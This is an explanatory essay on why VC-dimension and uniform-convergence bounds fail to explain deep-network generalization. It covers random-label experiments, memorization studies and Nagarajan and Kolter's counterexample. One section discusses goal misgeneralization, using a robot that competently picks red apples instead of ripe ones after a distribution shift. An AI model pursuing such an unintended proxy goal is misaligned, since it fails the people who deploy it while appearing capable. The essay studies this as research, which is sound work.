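# Why classical generalization theory failed to explain deep networks, and what that means for theories of learned goals

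## What do theories of generalization and of learned goals try to guarantee?

In machine learning, generalization is the ability of a learned function to give correct answers on examples not used in its training. Statistical learning theory studies mathematically when this happens. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid its foundations around 1970, and its best-known results guarantee that a learner too limited to fit arbitrary data will perform well on new data. Deep neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, can fit arbitrary data. They still generalize well, and the best-known results do not explain why.

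A newer body of theory deals with learned goals. Developers often train an AI agent by rewarding its behaviour, and they want to know what it will pursue in situations that training never included. Researchers have proved that behaviour in training does not always determine this. It is less clear whether their proofs describe real trained networks any better than the classical results on generalization did, and the answer depends partly on what each theory tries to guarantee.

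Theories of generalization and of learned goals both start from the difficulty that more than one function or goal can fit the same training data. A function that recognizes cats fits a hundred labelled photographs of cats and dogs, but so does a function that labels those hundred correctly and answers "dog" for every other picture. Similarly, if a fruit-picking robot earned full reward in an orchard where the ripe apples were exactly the red ones, its record fits both the goal of picking ripe apples and the goal of picking red ones. Something other than the data must determine which candidate is learned. This is usually called inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning method choose one function over others that fit the data equally well.

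### Training error and true error

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the formal set-up with papayas. A newcomer to an island wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good, and can learn from a sample of papayas that have already been tasted. The papayas come from a source, called the training distribution, that produces each combination of colour, softness and taste with a certain probability. The newcomer sees the sample but does not know the distribution. The theory assumes that the examples in the sample are drawn independently from the training distribution, and that future examples will be drawn from it too. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, describe this as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but one that the puzzle of deep learning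 does not cast doubt on.

The assumption gives meaning to two quantities. The training error of a prediction rule is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it makes a mistake on a new example drawn from the training distribution. A learner can calculate the training error but not the true error, so people estimate the true error on a test set of examples kept out of training. The generalization gap is the true error minus the training error. A small gap does not by itself mean good performance. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) point out in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* that an untrained network has almost no gap, because it does equally badly on training examples and new ones.

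The simplest learning method, empirical risk minimization, picks the function with the lowest training error. This can fail completely without some restriction on the functions it may pick. For example, it could pick a rule that repeats the recorded taste of each papaya in the sample and answers "not tasty" for any papaya it has not seen. This rule overfits the sample. Its training error is zero, but if half of all papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, its true error is one half, no better than a coin toss.

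No general-purpose learning method avoids the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that applies to any learner whose sample is smaller than half the number of possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a distribution on which some function makes no mistakes, but the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of a true error of one eighth or more. The proof uses a set of inputs twice the size of the sample and averages over every possible way of labelling it. The learner sees at most half of these inputs. Across all the labellings, each unseen input has either label equally often, so on average the learner gets half of the unseen labels wrong, and on some labelling it must do at least that badly. To do better, a learner needs to favour some labellings in advance, and the classical way to do this is to restrict it to a chosen class of functions.

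### Uniform convergence and the price of searching

The gap between training error and true error is easy to control for a single function fixed before anyone looks at the data. The function gets each example right or wrong, so its training error is an average over independent trials, and this average approaches the true error as the number of examples grows. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the two differ by more than ε with n examples is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

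A learner, however, chooses its function after seeing the data, which makes a lucky fit more likely. One person guessing ten coin tosses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. If a thousand people guess at random and independently, the chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is about 62%, but that success is no reason to expect the same person to guess later tosses correctly. In the same way, a learner that searches through many functions may find one that fits the sample by luck.

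The classical remedy is uniform convergence. A class of functions has this property if, given enough examples, there is a high probability that training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once, whatever the training distribution. The guarantee then holds no matter how the learner chooses a function from the class.

For a finite class, two steps are enough to prove this. Let H be the class and |H| the number of functions in it. By Hoeffding's inequality, each function has a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nε²) of showing a misleading training error. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any function in H misleads is at most 2|H|·exp(−2nε²). Set this equal to a small tolerated probability of failure δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every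 function in the class satisfies

gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as the class gets larger. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.4 percentage points for a single function, 2.3 for a thousand functions, and 3.0 for a million. Practitioners rely on this whenever they use a validation set, a batch of examples held out for the purpose, to choose among finished models. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, treats validation as learning from a small finite class.

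### The bound for a real network

In theory, a neural network's weights are real numbers, so its hypothesis class is infinite, but a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, which makes the class finite. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call treating the class as finite in this way the discretization trick, and recommend it for rough estimates.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a small version of Inception, an image classifier, with 1,649,402 parameters. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training pictures in ten categories such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. At 32 bits per parameter, the network has at most 2 to the power of 52,780,864 possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 36.6 million, and the term with δ is too small to matter. Dividing by 2n, or 100,000,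 gives about 366, and the square root of that is about 19.

So the theory guarantees only that the gap is at most 19, when the error cannot exceed 1. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is correct but gives no information, because it is higher than the largest possible value or than the error from random guessing (0.9 for ten equally common categories). When Zhang and colleagues trained the network with two standard aids, it fitted all its training images and classified 89% of the test images correctly, so the real gap was about 0.11.

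Refining the calculation does not make the bound useful. With only one bit per parameter, the bound would still be 3.4. A sharper inequality for functions with zero training error gives a bound of roughly ln|H| divided by n, but here that is more than 700. At 32 bits per parameter, the original bound would fall below 1 only with more than 18 million training images, and to 0.1 with about 1.8 billion.

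*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats ln|H| as a description length, the amount of information needed to single out one member of the class. Singling out one setting of this network's parameters takes 52.8 million bits, while the labels of all 50,000 images together take about 166,000 bits. Because the description is about 300 times longer than the labels it accounts for, a setting could easily fit them by luck, and the bound allows for the worst such case.

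### Capacity: VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting the functions in a class is a crude measure, since many of them may behave almost alike. A better measure is the class's capacity, meaning how freely it can fit arbitrary labels. For example, a threshold rule on the number line outputs 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. If the threshold is stored in 64 bits, there can be up to 2^64 such rules, but the class has low capacity because no rule in it can output 0 at one point and 1 at a point further to the right.

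The best-known measure of capacity for two-label problems is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class of functions shatters a set of points if its functions can produce every possible labelling of those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. The class of thresholds has a VC dimension of 1.

The VC dimension of straight lines in the plane, with one label on each side, is 3. The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) count the labellings that a line can produce for three points that do not lie on one line. A line can separate any one point from the other two, which gives three splits, or leave all three on the same side, which gives a fourth. Swapping the labels of the two sides doubles this to eight, which covers every possible labelling. No set of four points allows every labelling. If the points are the corners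 of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other, and if one point is inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them.

A family of classifiers can have more capacity than its number of parameters suggests. Lines in the plane take three numbers to describe and have VC dimension 3, but a standard example with a single parameter, θ, has infinite VC dimension. It labels a number x with 1 if sin(θx) is positive and with 0 otherwise. To shatter three points, we can list the eight patterns of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, one below the other. Each column, read downwards and followed by a 1, gives the binary digits of one point. The points are 0.000011111, 0.001100111 and 0.010101011 in binary. If θ is π times 2 to the power m, the sign of the sine depends only on the m-th digit, and is positive for 0 and negative for 1. The values of m from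 1 to 8 therefore produce all eight labellings. The same construction works for any number of points, given enough digits, because a large enough θ makes the sine oscillate as fast as needed.

Rademacher complexity measures capacity on a particular sample. Give each of the n inputs a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a fair coin, find the function in the class that agrees best with these random labels, and record the average of label times prediction. This is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the function is right exactly half the time. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the result over all coin tosses:

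R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) · Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ],

where σᵢ is the random label of input xᵢ. For lines and three points in general position it is exactly 1, since a line can match every labelling. For the four corners of a square it is 15/16: lines match 14 of the 16 labellings and get three corners out of four right on the other two. A class that contains only the two constant rules, "always +1" and "always −1", scores about 0.08 on a hundred points.

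By both measures, the network is still almost as flexible as the crude count suggested. The capacity of neural networks grows with the number of weights. Zhang and colleagues found that such networks can fit random labels, and so estimated their Rademacher complexity at close to 1, the maximum.

### What the fundamental theorem settles, and what it leaves open

For problems with two labels, the central result is the fundamental theorem of statistical learning: a class has the uniform convergence property if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Finite VC dimension is also equivalent to the success of empirical risk minimization, meaning that with enough examples its true error will probably be close to the lowest in the class, whatever the distribution. If the VC dimension is d, the number of examples needed to bring the gap below ε with probability at least 1 − δ is, up to constant factors,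 (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible distribution. It is commonly misread to mean that learners with very large classes will fail. When the VC dimension is infinite, for every learner and sample size there is some distribution on which the learner does badly, but that distribution may look nothing like photographs or English sentences. A high-capacity class may still work well on a restricted collection of distributions that happen to suit it. Sterkenburg and his co-authors write in a footnote that a simple class is necessary and sufficient for the guarantee, but that "successful generalization is possible absent such a guarantee."

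A network stored on a computer can represent only a finite class of functions, so the theorem applies to it, but the guarantee begins only at sample sizes larger than anyone trained on. Deep learning therefore never contradicted the theorems, but it did contradict the explanation people had drawn from them, that a method generalizes because its class is small.

Some bounds of a similar age do not depend on the size of the class. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) highlights a variant of the finite-class bound that gives each function h a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data and replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). A function with a high weight has a tight bound even if the class is enormous. Wilson argues that such bounds do apply to deep networks, and that these networks posed a problem for only part of the older theory.

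### Underfitting, overfitting and regularization

Limiting the class can exclude every function that predicts well. The true error of a learner that minimizes training error is the sum of two parts. The approximation error is the true error of the best function in the class, and it is high if no function in the class fits the problem well. The estimation error is the additional error that results when the learner picks a different function because that function did well on the particular sample. Enlarging the class can lower the approximation error and never raises it, but it tends to raise the estimation error.

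Suppose someone has ten noisy measurements of a quantity that rises and then levels off. A straight line underfits the data because it misses the bend, however many measurements there are. A polynomial of degree nine can pass exactly through all ten points, but it usually swings wildly between them. A quadratic or cubic curve probably does best. In the textbook picture, error on new data plotted against capacity forms a U. Error falls as capacity increases until the class is rich enough for the task, then rises as the class becomes able to fit noise.

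Classical theory does not strictly prove that the error curve is U-shaped. Uniform convergence gives an upper bound on estimation error that rises with capacity, but the true error may lie far below that bound. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the analysis of approximation error remains informal, because it depends on what one knows about the problem. The curve was still a reasonable expectation, and it matched a good deal of statistical practice.

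Classical theory also gave practitioners two ways to limit complexity: choose a small class, or keep a large class and penalize complexity within it. The second is called explicit regularization. The learner minimizes training error plus a penalty, accepting a slightly worse fit for a simpler function. Vapnik's structural risk minimization is the version closest to the theory. It arranges classes in order of increasing capacity and sets each function's penalty according to the uniform convergence bound of the first class that contains it. In the polynomial example, one could allow a high degree but penalize higher powers of x more heavily, so that the curve bends only where this improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. For neural networks, the usual tools are weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Practitioners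 also use data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, such as cropped images. Engineers seldom calculated the bounds when designing such methods, and used the theory more as a general justification for constraining the learner.

### Goals and goal misgeneralization

In the theory of learned goals, an agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each available action in a given situation. A reward function assigns a number to each step, based on the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state that followed. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

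*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses "goal" as another word for a reward function, so that one policy can be scored against several goals. Saying that a trained agent has a goal makes the further claim that pursuing a certain reward function describes what the agent does, including in new situations. This claim is about behaviour, and the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), for instance, does not require the agent to represent the goal internally or to want anything.

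During training, the fruit-picking robot received a reward of 1 for every ripe apple in the basket and 0 for anything else. The training orchard had only one variety of apple, which reddens just as it ripens. "Pick ripe apples" and "pick red apples" are therefore both training-compatible goals, because pursuing either would have earned full reward throughout training. The owners then move the robot to an orchard with two other varieties. One reddens in July and ripens in September, and the other is still green when ripe. A difference like this between the situations in training and those encountered later is called a distribution shift.

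Three things might happen. The robot may pick the ripe green apples and leave the hard, sour red ones, as its designers intended. It may get stuck because the new trees have an unfamiliar shape, which would be a failure of capability. Or it may move between the rows without trouble, reach past the ripe green apples and skilfully pick the red ones. The third outcome is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent in the new situation but pursues something other than the goal it was trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which requires low reward in the new environment and behaviour that looks more like the pursuit of some reward function than like the output of an undirected mechanism. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the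 new setting. If the robot could not detect ripeness in a green apple at all, they would count the case as a failure of capability.

Even a perfect guarantee from learning theory would not rule this out, because it would cover only fresh draws from the training distribution. Those are more trees from the first orchard, where both goals lead to the same behaviour. A theory of learned goals has to cover the second orchard, where they lead to different behaviour.

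Shah and colleagues say that the goal the robot learns depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance, such as the random initial values of its weights. Langosco and colleagues expect inductive bias to matter most. They suspect that an agent will tend to learn a stand-in for the intended goal when the stand-in is easier to learn, as redness may well be easier than ripeness. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of their theorems. They prove that goal misgeneralization is possible under ordinary training by reward, but they do not estimate how likely it is.

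## What did it show that networks can fit random labels?

The bound of 19 for the small Inception network covers every possible setting of its weights, including settings that training might never produce. The classical explanation could still be right if training led only to functions from a much smaller class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, an updated reprint of the 2016 paper, call the size of this reachable class the effective capacity. They probed it by training networks on data with no pattern to learn.

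### The randomization experiments

Zhang and colleagues replaced each label in a standard image dataset with a randomly chosen category, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "airplane". Each picture kept its random label throughout training. Since no rule connected pictures to labels, no learner could do better than chance on new pictures, and one might have expected training to stall.

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" tested a small Inception network, a small version of AlexNet (the image classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012), and two plain networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, all on CIFAR-10. It kept the learning rate and other training settings the same as for the true labels, and switched off explicit regularization. The table gives each network's accuracy in percent.

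| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

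Inception reached the 89.05% test accuracy mentioned earlier with random cropping and weight decay. The random-label run used neither, so the fair comparison for its 9.78% test accuracy is the 85.75% that Inception reached on the true labels without them.

Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. The training error hardly moved at first, then fell quickly once the network began to fit. Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger Inception network on ImageNet with random labels, using about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. It fitted 95.20% of the training labels and got 0.11% of the test images right, where guessing would get 0.1%. They had not tuned any settings for the random labels.

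In other runs, Zhang and colleagues kept the true labels but altered the images. They shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, shuffled each image differently, or replaced the images with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The networks could still fit the training data, and they began to fit the noise images sooner than they did real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do, which makes it easier for a network to assign them arbitrary labels.

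In other experiments, only some of the labels were random. The networks still fitted every training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. So at intermediate levels, the networks learned whatever signal remained and memorized the random labels.

### Why no measure that ignores the labels can explain the difference

Suppose someone proves an upper bound on the generalization gap that depends on the architecture, the training method, the images and the number of examples, but not on the labels. The bound is then the same for true and random labels. The real gap on random labels is about 0.9, because the network makes no training errors but can only guess on new images. A correct bound cannot be lower than that, unless the sample is a rare unlucky one. The bound must therefore also be at least 0.9 for the true labels, which makes it vacuous,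 since the real gap there is 0.14.

This argument doesn't require calculating any capacity measure, and it also applies to measures that nobody has proposed yet. In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) describe the result as showing that training performance can reveal "nothing at all" about performance on new examples.

The result also rules out saving the classical theory by appealing to effective capacity, the idea that training can reach only a simple class of functions. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, if that were so, training error would have to stay close to true error. Random labels raise the true error to 0.9, so the training error would have been high too, but it was zero.

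Rademacher complexity depends on the images but not on their true labels. It measures how well a class of networks can match random labels on those images, averaged over all random labellings, which is almost what the experiment tested. One run is good evidence about that average, because changing one of the n labels changes the best achievable agreement by at most 2/n. With two categories and 50,000 images, the result would rarely differ from the average by more than about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues used ten categories, but they expect the same behaviour with two, so they estimate that the Rademacher complexity is close to 1.

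Fitting one random labelling does not prove that a network can shatter the images, but the Sauer–Shelah lemma still lets us infer a large VC dimension. It limits how many labellings of n points a class of VC dimension d can produce. With 50,000 images and two labels, a class of VC dimension 24,000 can produce fewer than one in a billion billion of the possible labellings. A network that fits labels chosen by coin tosses therefore almost certainly belongs to a class with a VC dimension of around half the number of images or more. The classical bound is uninformative here because it needs many more examples than the VC dimension.

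Uniform stability is a property of the training method, not of a class of functions. A method is uniformly stable if replacing any single example in any training set barely changes the error on any input. Stable methods have small generalization gaps. However, a network trained on random labels gives an image its arbitrary label if the image was in the training set, and has only a one-in-ten chance of giving that label otherwise, so one example makes a large difference. Because the definition covers every training set, this failure means that the method is not uniformly stable on photographs with true labels either. Weaker definitions of stability take the data into account. The weakest is equivalent to having a small generalization gap, and Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have found it hard to use.

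The argument does not apply to bounds that depend on the labels or on the particular function that training produced. Some of these bounds use the margin, which *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) defines as the network's score for the correct category minus its highest score for any other. A network might fit true labels with wide margins and random labels with narrow ones, so a margin bound could be low for the true labels and high for the random ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues credit the machine learning theorist Mikhail Belkin with observing that the experiments do not rule out such bounds. There is also some evidence that a bound can reflect structure in the data. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), the bounds became worse when the researchers trained on text with scrambled word order.

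### Explicit regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient

The classical theory might still explain generalization if explicit regularization confines training to a simpler part of the class. Zhang and colleagues tested this by turning weight decay, dropout and data augmentation on and off.

Without explicit regularization, Inception lost about three percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is still about 600 times better than guessing. Data augmentation alone raised it to 72.95%. Explicit regularization therefore helps, sometimes a great deal, but networks can generalize without it. Architecture mattered more than regularization on CIFAR-10. In the table, Inception beats the plain network with three hidden layers by 33 points, although both fit the training images perfectly and the plain network has slightly more parameters.

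Regularization also did not reliably prevent memorization. With weight decay, Inception and the plain network with three hidden layers still fitted all the random labels on CIFAR-10, and the plain network with one hidden layer fitted 99.21% of them. On ImageNet, Inception fitted 91.18% of the random labels even with both dropout and weight decay.

AlexNet was the exception, since its training on random labels failed to converge with weight decay. Weight decay may have made the labels impossible to fit, or only hard to fit with that training procedure. Either way, the result gives the classical explanation little support, because AlexNet did not depend on weight decay to generalize. Without it, the same network fitted nearly all the random labels, yet its test accuracy when trained on the true labels fell only from 77.36% to 76.07%.

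In an earlier experiment, reported in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing size and no explicit regularization. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training set perfectly. Test error kept falling as they added more units, although by the classical account this should only have increased the risk of overfitting. The same happened when they gave 5% of the training images random labels. Neyshabur and colleagues believed that in a large network the vast majority of weight settings with zero training error would overfit badly. If so, counting those settings would have led to the wrong prediction. They inferred that the training method steers towards solutions that are simple in some sense they could not yet specify.

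### Two layers are enough to fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that fitting arbitrary labels does not take a very large network. For any n different inputs, each described by d numbers, a network with two layers and 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs. It has the form

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(⟨a, x⟩ − bⱼ, 0), with j running from 1 to n.

Here a consists of d weights, and there are n weights bⱼ and n weights wⱼ. The expression ⟨a, x⟩ multiplies each number in the input by the matching weight in a and adds up the results, which places the input at a point on a line. Almost any choice of a puts different inputs at different points. We can then number the inputs from left to right and choose b₁ to the left of the first point, b₂ between the first and the second, and so on. The j-th unit outputs zero for every input to the left of bⱼ, so it affects only the j-th input and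 those after it. We can therefore choose w₁ to fit the first label, then w₂ to fit the second without changing the output for the first input, and continue through the last label.

Suppose three inputs land at 1, 2 and 3 and have the labels 1, 0 and 1. Let the b's be 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. At the first point only the first unit is active, with the value 0.5, so w₁ must be 2. At the second point that unit contributes 3, so w₂ must be −6 to cancel it. At the third point the first two units contribute 5 and −9, so w₃ must be 10 to bring the total to 1.

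For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 2,352 numbers each, the construction needs 102,352 weights. The small Inception network has about 16 times as many. The experiments, not the theorem, provide the evidence that ordinary training would find such weights and that a network with a different architecture can fit arbitrary labels equally well.

### Networks learn patterns before they memorize noise

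A network that can memorize noise may still learn real data differently. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* by training a network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, the network got many examples right every time and many others wrong every time. With noise, the examples differed much less in difficulty. If the network were only memorizing, all examples should be about equally hard, so real data evidently contain shared patterns that networks pick up early.

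Networks also learned general patterns before they memorized noise. When Arpit and colleagues randomized some of the labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then declined as it fitted the noise. Adding more examples lengthened training much more when the images were noise than when they were real, because a new photograph of a frog partly resembles earlier ones, while each noise image has to be memorized separately.

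Zhang and colleagues had shown that networks generalize without regularization, which remains true, but Arpit and colleagues found that regularization can slow memorization selectively. Dropout in particular could greatly reduce how well a network fitted random labels while hardly affecting its accuracy on real ones. Arpit and colleagues concluded that a measure of capacity that ignores the data is unlikely to explain generalization, which agrees with the argument from random labels.

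Networks that memorize random labels also resemble each other less than networks trained on true labels. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, compared the two and summarized the difference as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reported that networks which had memorized the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on unseen images. The training data didn't determine those answers, and there was no shared pattern to make the networks agree.

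A network trained on random labels still learns something about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. The second round went faster than training from scratch, even after they corrected for changes in the overall size of the weights. They traced part of the benefit to the first layer, whose weights had lined up with the main directions in which small patches of the images vary. But with a different starting scale for the weights and a different number of random categories, the second round was slower than training from scratch. Final accuracy on real labels was lower whether the second round was faster or slower.

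### Memorization in language models

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, ran an experiment close to the partly randomized condition with small language models. They trained a four-layer model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and gave 5% of them answers in which every digit was wrong. They measured performance on the first digit of the answer. By the end of training, the model reproduced the wrong answers and still solved new additions almost perfectly. Around step 4,000, it gave the correct digit for nearly all the mislabelled additions, although training had never included the right answers to them. It began to switch to the wrong digits only after step 5,000.

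The model kept the correct computation even for additions whose wrong answers it had memorized. When Du and colleagues read out a prediction from its second layer, they got the correct digit for about half of these additions and the memorized one for about 10%. One layer later, the wrong digit had almost completely replaced the correct one. The model had apparently learned its exceptions on top of the general rule, which helps explain why the exceptions did so little damage. Du and colleagues used noise rates of at most 10% and expect generalization to collapse at higher rates. They also note that networks sometimes memorize first and generalize much later.

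Training on entirely random data shows how much a model can memorize. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random sequences of increasing total length. The amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure varies with the model and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to very small models and found about 0.8 bits. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a measurement of 2 bits when models saw each fact 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when they saw it 100 times.

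These limits affect how far the 2016 result extends. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens (words or pieces of words). If 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 tokens. It could not come close to fitting that much random text, so it doesn't have room to memorize everything in its initial training. It would have room to memorize smaller collections used in later training. A set of 100,000 examples with 500 tokens each, with every token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, would contain less than a billion bits, about 3% of what the model could store.

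## Could a sharper uniform-convergence bound have explained the networks' success?

The random-label experiments ruled out bounds that ignore the labels, but not bounds that count only the functions that training reaches on the data at hand. Developers usually train networks by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that most reduces the error on the training examples. It might need to move the weights only a short way to fit true labels and much further to fit random ones, so a bound based on that distance could be smaller for true labels. By 2019 researchers had published many bounds of this kind.

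### Bounds from weight norms and margins

A norm measures the size of a collection of numbers, such as a layer's weights. Many of the newer bounds use the distance from initialization, which is how far training has moved the weights from their starting values. Many also use the spectral norm of each layer, the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch an input. A network with small spectral norms cannot give very different outputs to similar inputs, which limits how freely it can fit arbitrary labels. Leaving out factors for depth and width, a typical bound looks roughly like this:

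gap ≤ (largest input × product of spectral norms × distance from initialization) / (margin × √n).

The margin appears in the bound because a network that scores the correct category far above the others would give the same answers if its weights changed slightly. The bound can therefore treat many similar networks as one.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) listed what a bound must do to explain generalization. It should be small enough to be informative, vary with width and depth as the actual gap between training and test error does, apply to the network that training returns rather than a modified copy, and rise with the share of random labels. No known bound did all of this. They added a requirement that others had mostly overlooked, which was that the bound should shrink at the same rate as the gap as the training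 set grows.

### The bounds grew with the training set

To test this requirement, Nagarajan and Kolter trained depth-5 networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST's handwritten digits. They updated the weights after each example and stopped each run once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With n training examples, test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43. The distance from initialization grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n. This growth outweighed the √n in the bounds' denominator, so the bounds grew roughly as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as many training images would cut test error by a factor of about 2.7 and make the bounds nearly five times larger.

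Whether the bounds grew depended on the training settings. When each update used 32 examples, the bounds fell, but only as n^−0.23, while test error fell as n^−0.44. In a network with one very wide hidden layer, the bounds fell at best as n^−0.066, while test error fell as n^−0.35. Older bounds based on the number of parameters are also vacuous for such networks, but they shrink as 1/√n, faster than these bounds, which use norms instead of the parameter count.

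A bound might still have worked with a better description of the region that training reaches, for example if networks trained on different samples all ended up close together, though far from where they started. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this by training from the same starting weights on two independent samples, and found that the distance between the two resulting networks also grew with n. Yet every network on the straight line between them had the same test error as those two. The region grew without filling up with bad networks, which suggested that the mistake was measuring its size at all.

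### A linear classifier that generalizes without a useful bound

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that uniform convergence can fail even for a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sum's sign.

Each input in their example has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is independent of the label and consists of D random numbers, with D much larger than n. Each number has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise part is close to 32.

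Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each example. Each step adds the example's input, multiplied by its label y, to the weights. At the end, the signal weights are 2nu, and the noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

An input's score is the classifier's output multiplied by the correct label, so a positive score means a correct answer. The signal part contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to every score. The sum in the noise part includes each training example's own noise vector, whose dot product with itself adds about 32 to that example's score. The noise in a new input is almost at right angles to the sum, because random vectors in a space with very many dimensions almost always are. If D is a thousand times n, the noise part's contribution to a new input's score has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about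 1.

The last row of the table covers a companion dataset, made from the training sample by reversing the sign of every noise vector and keeping the signal and the label.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise, about | Total, about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 | correct |
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 | almost always correct |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | −32 | −28 | wrong |

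With these numbers, the classifier makes no training errors and misclassifies fewer than one new example in 20,000, but it gets every example in the companion dataset wrong. That dataset is as probable as the original sample, because a normal distribution with mean 0 gives a vector and its negative the same probability.

The norm of the weights in this example is about 6√n, so it grows with the training set, as the norms did on MNIST. A standard Rademacher complexity bound divides this norm by √n and by the margin, so the bound does not shrink as n grows.

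### Why even the tightest version fails

The theorem rules out more than this one bound, because Nagarajan and Kolter gave uniform convergence the smallest class it could use. Fix the training distribution, the training method and a small tolerated probability of failure δ. Choose a collection C of samples with total probability of at least 1 − δ, and keep only the functions that the method returns on samples in C. If h_T is the function learned from sample T, the tightest algorithm-dependent bound is

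min over C of max over S and T in C of | true error of h_T − error of h_T on S |.

A smaller class would leave out functions that the method may well return, so it could not support a guarantee.

In the linear example, this bound is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the true error almost never exceeds. To see why, draw a sample T at random and call its noise-negated companion T′. Four conditions matter:

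- T is in the collection C.
- T′ is in C.
- The true error of h_T is at most ε.
- h_T misclassifies all of T′.

Each condition fails with probability at most δ, including for T′, because T′ has the same distribution as T. If δ is below 1/4, the probability that at least one of the four conditions fails is below 1, so some sample meets all four. Its classifier has a true error of at most ε and an error of 1 on T′, a difference of at least 1 − ε. Leaving such companions out of C would not help, because every sample is the companion of another, so leaving them all out would make C empty.

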